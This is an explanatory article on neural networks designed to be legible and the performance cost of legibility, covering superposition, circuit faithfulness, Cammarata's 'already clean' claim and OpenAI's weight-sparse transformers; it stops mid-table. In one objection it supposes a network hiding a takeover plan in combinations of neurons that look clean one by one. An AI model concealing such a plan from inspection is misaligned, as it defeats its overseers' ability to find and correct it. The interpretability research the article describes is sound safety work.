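# Neural networks designed to be legible, and what legibility costs in performance

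## What makes a network legible, and how the price of legibility is counted

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. People write the procedure that adjusts the weights but not the weights themselves, and a modern language model has billions of them. Researchers who study how such a model reaches its answers usually rely on post hoc interpretation, which starts after training and uses tools that had no role in it. A smaller line of work makes networks legible by design, changing the architecture or the training so that people can understand the network's own parts.

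Networks designed to be legible include language models with nearly all weights at zero, models that split their work among specialised sub-networks, networks built from curves that a person can plot, and models whose predictions pass through named concepts. Most have needed more computing or made worse predictions than ordinary networks. This trade-off interests people who want to check AI systems for unsafe behaviour. It is also relevant to the older idea of a seed AI, a system able to improve its own design.

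### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a language model's only task is to close brackets. After "( x" it should produce ")", and after "[ x" it should produce "]".

A language model cuts text into tokens (here "(", "[" and "x") and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each place in the list is a channel. This model is made up, so its six channels can have names: bracket, kind, copy, verdict, digit and spare. The tokens "(" and "[" both start with 2 in the bracket channel, but in the kind channel "(" starts with 1 and "[" with −1. The letter "x" starts with zeros in every channel, and a numeral would start with 1 in the digit channel.

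Layers then add to the stream one after another. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has an attention part and a bank of neurons (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the stream as it enters the layer. Both parts read the stream and add their result back to it.

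Attention carries information from one token to another. For the last token, an attention head computes a score against every token so far and turns the scores into shares that sum to 1 (raise e to each score, then divide by the total). It then multiplies each token's value by its share and adds the results. In this model, a token's score is the number in its bracket channel, and its value is the number in its kind channel. For "( x" the scores are 2 and 0. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the bracket gets 88% of the attention. The head computes 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 = 0.88 and adds it to the copy channel of "x".

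A neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the channels passed through a fixed function, which here turns negative numbers into zero. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as two lists of weights, one for reading the stream and one for writing to it. The toy model has three neurons. The round neuron reads the copy channel with weight 2 and writes to the verdict channel with weight 1. The square neuron reads and writes to the same channels with weights −2 and −1, respectively. The digit neuron reads the digit channel and writes to the spare one, which does not affect the choice of bracket. At the end, the model gives ")" a score equal to the verdict and "]" the negative of the verdict, then turns the two scores into probabilities as before.

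| Text | Copy channel | Round neuron | Square neuron | Verdict | Probability of the right bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( x | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 | 97% |
| [ x | −0.88 | 0 | 1.76 | −1.76 | 97% |

The weights are the same in both rows, but the activations differ. Three neurons that read from and write to six channels have 36 possible weights, and only six of these are nonzero. The number of nonzero weights is the layer's L0, and a network with a low L0 for its size is weight-sparse. The layer is also activation-sparse, because only one neuron fires on each text. In a dense network, nearly all 36 weights would be nonzero. In real dense models, each neuron connects to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

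### Circuits, and how to test an account of one

Suppose training had also given the round neuron a reading weight of 2 on the digit channel. It would then fire at 1.76 after a round bracket and at 2 on a bare numeral, and someone watching it could not tell which had made it fire. Every numeral would also push the model towards ")", and other weights would have to cancel that push. A neuron like this, which responds to several seemingly unrelated things, is called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on the activation changes the model's behaviour for both of the unrelated concepts. One suspected cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

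A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. In the toy model, the circuit that closes brackets consists of the attention head, the round and square neurons, and the connections between them. To test whether they have found the right circuit, researchers disable parts and watch the output. In mean ablation, they fix a part's activation at its average value. If round and square brackets are equally common, the round neuron averages 0.88. Freezing it at that value lowers the probability of the right bracket from 97% to 85% on either text. Freezing the square neuron as well makes the verdict always zero, so each bracket is equally likely. Freezing the digit neuron does not affect the choice between the two brackets.

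An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes. The usual standard for a circuit is that removing it should break the behaviour it explains (necessity), and that it should still produce that behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

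The toy model also shows two ways ablation can mislead. First, freezing one neuron at a time causes only a modest loss, because the other partly compensates, so a researcher might underrate both. Second, freezing the round neuron at 0.88 puts the network in a state that never arises on these texts, where that neuron's activation is always 0 or 1.76. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use mean ablation throughout and concede that it is an imperfect measure. For full confidence, they would want some form of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent (another text with a round bracket, say) and checks that the behaviour survives.

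### After training, or by design

Post hoc tools usually work on an approximation of the network. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of how much this rewriting loses. With a 16-million-direction autoencoder inserted into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This loss affects the explanation, while the deployed model is unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues also argue that training for performance alone and interpreting afterwards may be the wrong order if the goal is a model that is both capable and interpretable, since the developer has to train the model and then do further work to take it apart.

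The border is partly a matter of definition. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legible designs, draws it by causal necessity. A method counts as intrinsic if its readable components "lie on the critical computation path", so that changing them directly changes the output. In the toy model, setting the round neuron's writing weight to zero changes the answer. Editing an autoencoder that sits beside a network changes only the description of the network, unless someone splices the autoencoder into it.

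The test excludes readable accounts that stand outside the network, but it doesn't show whether the parts inside are readable. Every neuron in a dense network also passes, because it lies on the path of computation and changing it changes the output. In hybrid designs, some information flows through named concepts and some through an unlabelled side channel that preserves performance. The survey counts these as intrinsic designs that give up part of the match between explanation and computation.

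The survey sorts designs by five principles. Functional transparency means computations with an explicit mathematical form. Concept alignment ties internal variables to human concepts, and representational decomposability keeps different factors in separate subspaces. Explicit modularization divides the work among modules and uses a router to choose between them, while latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise standard network to use few of its weights or activations. The principles overlap, and not everyone agrees on which designs to include. Barez and colleagues treat models with predefined concepts as separate from legible design, arguing that people fix the concepts in advance and the model cannot reveal any they failed to list. They also treat legibility as a spectrum. No current design makes a model's computation fully or immediately understandable.

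### Four things "legible" can mean

The word covers at least four properties, and a network can have one without the others.

In one sense, a network is legible if each of its behaviours has a small circuit. To measure this, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of parts that still did it well enough. These parts, called nodes, are single neurons, single attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. A connection, or edge, is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges over all tasks. The great merit of circuit size is that anyone can recompute it, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture everything people mean by interpretable.

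Another criterion for legibility is that each unit has one meaning. Researchers have mostly applied this criterion to neurons, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) apply it to single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, run the model over a body of text, and collect the places where its predictions shift most. A language model reads those places and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. One weight, for instance, mattered around speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

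A rule then has to pass two checks. With the weight switched off everywhere except where the rule holds, most of the lost performance should come back:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule holds − normal loss) ÷ (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss)

Switching the weight on only where the rule fails should undo little of the damage caused by removing it. The inverse is the fraction of the damage undone this way, and recovery is the fraction undone by switching the weight on only where the rule holds. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and the passing score is 0.75. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Switching it on only where the rule holds reduces that increase to 0.002, while switching it on only where the rule fails reduces it to 0.009. Recovery is 0.8 and the inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.8 and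 the rule passes. A rule may also hold at no more than half of all positions, which excludes the trivial rule "always".

On fresh text, about 15% and 10% of the sampled nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Using fresh text matters because when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the rules on the text they were derived from, 12% of the weights passed even in Pythia-70m, the dense model that had 0.4% on fresh text. A weight that passes is legible only in a limited sense, since its rule describes when the weight matters but not what it does.

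Legible can also mean that the functions inside the network are readable. A simple example is the generalised additive model, a statistical method from the 1980s in which the prediction is a constant plus one function of each input:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An additive model might predict a house's price by adding a base figure, a curve for floor area and a curve for age. A person can plot each curve and see the whole model. Such models cannot express much about how inputs interact. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks stack learnable curves in layers to overcome this limit.

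Finally, the output may decompose into named parts. Every layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is the starting values plus everything the attention heads and neurons added. A dense model's output is therefore already a sum of parts, but those parts have no names. A concept bottleneck provides named parts by passing the prediction through variables such as "positive about the food". Backpack language models, another design in the survey by Gao and colleagues, build the output as a weighted sum of vectors, each representing one sense of one word.

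In the altered toy model, the round neuron has an extra connection to the digit channel, which gives it two meanings. The circuit for closing brackets is still as small as before, because pruning for that task removes the new connection. A network whose circuits have shrunk may therefore be interpretable at the level of circuits but not of individual units. More generally, Gao and colleagues note in their survey that structural properties such as sparsity do not guarantee that features have a clear meaning.

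### Four ways to count the price

The basic measure of a language model is its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The toy model gives the correct token a probability of 97%, which is a loss of 0.03. Freezing the round neuron raises the loss to 0.16. Guessing between two tokens at 50% each would give a loss of 0.69.

The simplest measure of the performance given up for legibility is the extra loss of a legible model over a dense one of equal size. Size can mean the total number of weights or the number of nonzero weights, so the comparison needs to state which. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with a billion weights has a million nonzero ones. It will compare poorly with a dense model of a billion weights, but possibly well with one of a million. Gao and colleagues found that widening their sparse models while holding the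 number of nonzero weights fixed made the models more capable and their circuits smaller.

Most users notice benchmark scores, the share of test questions a model gets right, but these can stay the same when the loss changes a lot. Freezing the round neuron multiplies the toy model's loss by about five, yet the right bracket remains the likelier one on both texts, so accuracy stays at 100%. On harder questions, where the right answer is only slightly more likely than the others, an equally large change in loss could lower the score by many points.

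The compute multiplier is how many times more compute a legible model needs to match a dense model's loss. It is useful because it can be roughly converted into money. Gao and colleagues put the multiplier at 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers, in both training and inference. The GPT-4 autoencoder test corresponds to a multiplier of 10.

A network's extra arithmetic and its extra running time can differ because of hardware throughput, the amount of useful work a chip does per second. A matrix with one nonzero entry in 1,000 needs, in principle, a thousandth of the multiplications that a full matrix does. A chip that stores it as a full grid performs all of them anyway, and most of them are multiplications by zero. Two groups with the same design and different software could therefore report quite different compute overheads, so it matters whether a reported multiplier refers to operations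 or hours.

Converting between loss and compute takes an assumption about how fast loss falls as compute grows. A common approximation concerns the excess loss, the part above a floor that no predictor could beat because text is partly unpredictable. It treats excess loss as proportional to compute raised to a negative power:

excess loss = a × C^(−α)

If α = 0.3 (an illustrative value, not measured from any particular model), a legible model with 5% more excess loss than a dense one needs 1.05^(1/0.3) ≈ 1.18 times the compute to match it. A model with a compute multiplier of 100 needs 100 times the compute to match a dense model, so with equal compute its excess loss is 100^0.3 ≈ 4 times as large. The multiplier of 10 in the GPT-4 test would correspond to about double the excess loss.

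The exponent carries much of the weight in these sums:

| α | Compute needed to cancel 5% more excess loss | Excess loss on a fixed budget at a multiplier of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.2 | 1.28 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.1 | 1.63 times | 1.6 times |

When loss falls slowly as compute increases (a low α), making up even a small deficit in loss takes a lot of extra compute, so a given compute multiplier means a smaller drop in prediction quality than it would at a higher α. The formula also assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale. If legible models improve with scale faster or slower than dense ones, a multiplier measured on small models will not hold for large ones.

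The estimate also depends on the loss floor, which nobody knows exactly and which has to be subtracted from the total loss that researchers publish. Suppose a dense model has a loss of 2.00 and a legible one 2.05, with α = 0.3. If the floor is zero, the legible model has 2.5% more excess loss and needs 1.09 times the compute. If the floor is 1.0, it needs 1.18 times the compute. If the floor is 1.8, it has 25% more excess loss and needs 2.1 times the compute.

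## Why legibility might cost performance, and the evidence that it need not

If legible networks perform much worse than ordinary ones, the reason may only be that the methods are young, in which case the gap should shrink as they improve. The gap could also reflect a limit that no training method can avoid. The usual reason for expecting a limit is superposition. If a network does so much with its limited size by letting features overlap, then forbidding overlap must reduce its performance. But the statistician and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that accurate models can often be simple, and work from 2026 suggests that ordinary networks are less tangled than most researchers had believed.

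### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks on artificial data. Each input was a list of features, most of them zero and the rest between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list and h is its compressed form. W assigns each feature a direction, b is a constant added to each output (the bias), and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

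A network with five features to represent in two dimensions could give two features an axis each and drop the other three. Or it could keep all five as arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's arrow. When only feature 1 is on, at full strength, it reads 1, but its two neighbours read cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the two far corners read cos 144° ≈ −0.81, although all four should read 0. These false readings are called interference.

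ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive readings of the other features, but it also cuts feature 1 to 0.69. Lengthening the arrows to 1.2 and setting the bias to −0.45 brings feature 1 back to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. So two numbers can carry five features without error, as long as only one feature is on at a time.

| Features on | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
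|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, features 1 and 3 nearly cancel, the bias removes what remains of them, and the network outputs feature 2 as on when it is off. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same error with words, in which a network with "dog" and "heart" on together may treat them as "apple".

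Whether the pentagon reduces error depends on how often features are on at once. Suppose each feature is independently on (1) or off (0). The table compares the pentagon's expected squared error, summed over all five features, with that of a network that gives two features an axis each and guesses the average for the other three.

| How often each feature is on | Error with two dedicated axes | Error with the pentagon |
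|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |

The pentagon performs far better than keeping only two features when features are rare, but far worse when they are common. The trained networks followed this pattern. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it used the pentagon. Versions without the ReLU never kept more features than they had dimensions.

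Features in language differ greatly in how often they occur, so a language model should give some features their own neurons and have others share. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the expected result as a spectrum, with dedicated neurons for the most common and important features and increasing overlap among rarer ones. If so, the neurons for common features would be the easiest to interpret, and a safety researcher looking for a rare and alarming behaviour would be searching among neurons that each represent several features.

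### Why forbidding overlap takes a wider network

Five features need five dimensions if they are not allowed to overlap. The pentagon's W has 10 entries (five arrows with two coordinates each), while the version without overlap has 25, of which only five are nonzero. The legible network therefore has fewer nonzero weights but a larger matrix. On a chip that multiplies by every zero, it needs two and a half times as many multiplications, and this ratio grows with the number of features the overlapping network packs into each dimension.

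Larger networks can pack features much more densely. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, which a bias can easily remove. The noise from these overlaps grows roughly as the square root of the number of active features. Ten active features produce noise of about 0.1, and 250 produce about 0.5, enough to confuse "on" with "off". So a network can represent a very large number of features if only a few are on at once.

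Storing features is easier than computing with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied networks that compute new features while features share neurons. The basic operation is AND, which is true when two features are both on. A single neuron can compute it by taking both features as input with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so the legible design uses one neuron for each AND. In their construction, each neuron takes many features as input, and the network recovers a particular AND by averaging over the neurons that receive both of its inputs. They proved that, with extra layers to clean up errors, a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a width of 10,000, that would be about a million features per layer.

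Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights, however the features overlap. For a million features (with logarithms to base 2), that is about 4,500 neurons and 20 million weights, up to constant factors. The legible design would need a million neurons, but only about three million nonzero weights, because each neuron has two reading weights and one writing weight. A fair comparison would also count the information needed to record where those weights are. Even so, superposition greatly reduces the number of neurons but saves few or no weights. This fits the gains that Gao and colleagues got from widening their sparse models.

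Neither proof shows that training finds such arrangements, or that text consists of yes-or-no features of this kind. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) come closer to real models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They took the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and controlled the amount of overlap through weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. With strong overlap, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions for many different mixes of common and rare features. This is because the average squared overlap of two random directions in d dimensions is 1/d, so doubling the width halves the interference. They also found that openly available language models overlap strongly and that their loss falls with width at about this rate. The match is suggestive, but researchers have proposed other mechanisms that produce similar curves. If Liu, Liu and Gore are right,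 larger models perform better partly because their features interfere less. A narrow network with no overlap would avoid interference too, but it would lose the rare features altogether.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the supposed conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She compared it with three rules that a computer had learned from the same kind of data. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check them by hand.

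She also had a general argument for expecting such models to exist. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and f* the best model in some class F. The Rashomon set is every model that does nearly as well:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. A large and varied set of such models probably includes a simple one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) added in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set, which would explain why simple rules do so well on crime and credit data.

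Rudin limited the claim about accuracy mostly to structured data with meaningful columns, and language differs from such data in important ways. A column headed "prior offences" already names a useful concept, whereas a language model starts from fragments of words and must build its own. On tabular problems, very different algorithms often reach about the same accuracy, but language models have kept improving with size. Text is noisy too, since many words could come next in most sentences, but over trillions of words of training text the noise averages out and small differences between models become measurable.

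The choice of F matters even more. If F is limited to networks of one width, it may contain no legible network with a competitive loss, assuming the capacity argument is right, but if F includes networks of any width, it may contain many. The sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues can match a dense model's loss, so such legible networks do exist, but they need many times the compute. Rudin's point about accuracy may well hold for language models while her conclusion about compute does not. Three rules take less compute to run than COMPAS, whereas a very wide sparse network takes far more than a dense one.

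Her complaint about post hoc explanation carries over more easily. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

### Small circuits in an ordinary model

Both arguments assume that an ordinary dense network is hard to read. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one form of that assumption, that neurons make poor building blocks for circuits and that researchers need sparse autoencoders to get small circuits.

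Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored every neuron for its contribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest scorers as the circuit, and evaluated it on 40 other pairs with mean ablation. The measure m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) ÷ (m for the whole model − m with nothing working)

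Completeness is the same fraction as faithfulness, but measured with the circuit disabled and the rest of the model working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model gives "are" a 4-point lead and the fully ablated model gives it none. If the circuit alone gives a 3.9-point lead, and removing it leaves a 0.1-point lead, its faithfulness is 0.975 and its completeness is 0.025.

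About 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on both. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at every token, so 200 is fewer than one in 2,000. The circuits were as sparse as those built from autoencoder features.

Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they treated the MLP's output to the residual stream as its neurons, but each channel of that output mixes contributions from every neuron that writes to it. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's activation before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual method of scoring a neuron's influence, which averages several noisy estimates, with one that needs a single pass through a simplified copy of the model. They always ran the final evaluation on the original model.

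Using neurons also avoids an autoencoder's approximation errors and extra training. In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step and changed the answer by steering them. Still, a small circuit is little evidence of what its neurons do elsewhere, because a neuron in an agreement circuit can fire on something quite different in the next sentence. Agreement is also among the simplest things a language model does.

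### Cammarata's essay

On 15 October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous cases of polysemantic neurons, and that the real causes were mostly fixable faults in architecture and tools. Cammarata had helped to establish the superposition explanation. He labelled the essay a working hypothesis.

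The essay's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that fires on cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it for years as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata now says that cats' faces and car fronts both contain a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. When Cammarata first studied the model, almost no neuron in its last layer made sense. After he retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, he found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

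Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts rather than mixing more unrelated ones. For example, a small model has one neuron for cars in general where a large model has many for particular kinds of car. The capacity argument would predict more mixing in the small versions, since it holds that networks overlap features because they run out of room. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing that remains to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related patterns during training. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also fired on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

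This fits poorly with the pentagon, which packs features together because they rarely occur at the same time, regardless of what they mean. But it concerns only what makes neurons fire. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 channels, so their writing directions must overlap. The stream can therefore have superposition even if each neuron has a clear meaning, and the capacity argument still largely applies there.

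### What "one main job" means

In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

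Cammarata counts a pole as having one function if a single description covers what it mainly does, even if it also does related things. He says the percentage depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what qualifies as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, so someone who counts weak activations may see three topics instead of one. Counting only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

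Some neurons seem to have a second function only because of the researcher's tools or ignorance. One neuron seemed to fire on "pr", on random-looking strings in web addresses, and on some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the strings and found "pr" words, according to a passage of the essay quoted in the newsletter thezvi. A fault in the tools also made the Titanic neuron look worse than it was. It often fires just before the word "boat", but the tool took only the preceding text into account.

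Cammarata contrasts these figures with a 2023 result from a project he had started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump from 1.7% to 90% was widely shared online, but the two figures measure different things. In the 2023 work, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and then use it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The 1.7% were the neurons whose predicted and real activations had a correlation of at least 0.7, meaning the explanation accounted for about half the variation. A neuron with one obvious function could fail because GPT-4 described it badly or misjudged how strongly it would fire. The 2026 test was whether a person with modern AI tools could see one main theme in the neuron.

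The 90% figure also comes from another model, and it is a percentage of poles rather than neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were clean independently, both would be clean in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and a neuron with two clean poles might still do a different job at each. The GPT-2 XL comparison at least uses the same network throughout. Its sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty in the 70% comes from the judging.

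### Objections, a revision and a companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubts that researchers could ever guarantee a complete picture this way. In Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one for socks, and a true description of each neuron would not reveal the plan.

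Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says the new text makes clear that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. That concession matters in practice. The shared shape may explain why one neuron responds to both, but someone who sees it fire still can't tell which of them is in the picture.

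The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), appeared on 10 November and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Under the power law from the previous section, with α = 0.3 and no floor, dividing the training compute by 1.1 would raise the loss by the same amount. If half the loss is floor, the factor is about 1.2. In the test that put a sparse autoencoder into GPT-4, the factor was 10. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and removed different things, but the gap is large.

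The companion paper also comes closer to measuring whether a neuron has "one main job". Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the damage that any simulation could have undone, though this figure covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

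Outsiders have begun to check how far this extends. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, applied the 2.9% budget to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
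| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A nearly complete account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would therefore involve 286,000 neurons, each perhaps readable alone. inneratom-ai also noticed that the Goodfire test did not touch the shared expert, a part of its model that is always active. Counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than the 7.8% implied by the headline figure. A better ranking of all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. The post has not been formally reviewed, and the promised test of the 90% claim has not yet appeared.

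testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different worry. People want interpretability largely because models behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training, so the prompts used in a test matter a great deal. A description that predicts a neuron on ordinary text might fail in exactly those situations.

Support came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower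 claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to add unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons tend to represent related concepts.

### What the price would buy

If the capacity argument holds for neurons as well as for the residual stream, inspecting a dense model cannot fully separate its rare features. They would be tangled in the trained network, and an autoencoder would recover them only approximately. A network designed to be legible could keep them apart, but only with extra width, so some of its inefficiency would be permanent. Better hardware for sparse matrices could reduce that inefficiency, because most of the weights in the wider network are zero.

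In Cammarata's view, ordinary networks already contain most of the meaning, so a developer who uses 100 times the compute to obtain readable neurons wastes nearly all of it. Even perfectly readable neurons may be unnecessary for some safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that ordinary neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a company that only wants a filter for such text can train a classifier.

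Nanda's objection is more compatible with legible designs. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous combination of neurons has to follow the connections, and even clean neurons in a dense model connect to thousands of others. Sparse weights leave fewer connections to follow. Single weights also passed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's checks far more often in sparse models than in dense ones. So even if Cammarata is right about neurons, weight sparsity could still be worth some loss of performance, because it could leave few enough connections between neurons for a person to read.

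## Weight-sparse transformers and the circuits found in them

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost all possible connections are absent. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, lead author Leo Gao explained why they made the weights sparse rather than the activations. Activation sparsity makes each feature fire rarely, but the feature can still connect to thousands of others. If most weights are zero, most features have no connection to each other, and overlapping features leave no stray weights. Gao considers having to train a special model a drawback, but he accepts it because it makes the circuits clean.

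### Training a network to keep few weights

The models are similar to GPT-2. Most have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context window of 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues trained them on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code, which they generated with models from the GPT-4 family. They made 10 billion of those tokens especially simple and repetitive, hoping that interesting circuits would then appear in small models.

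In ordinary training, an optimiser (here AdamW, a standard one) repeatedly works out a small change to every weight and applies it. Gao and colleagues added an operation after each step. In every weight matrix they kept a fixed share of the weights, the largest ones regardless of sign, and set the rest to zero. Here is one step for a made-up matrix that has four weights and may keep two:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
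|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
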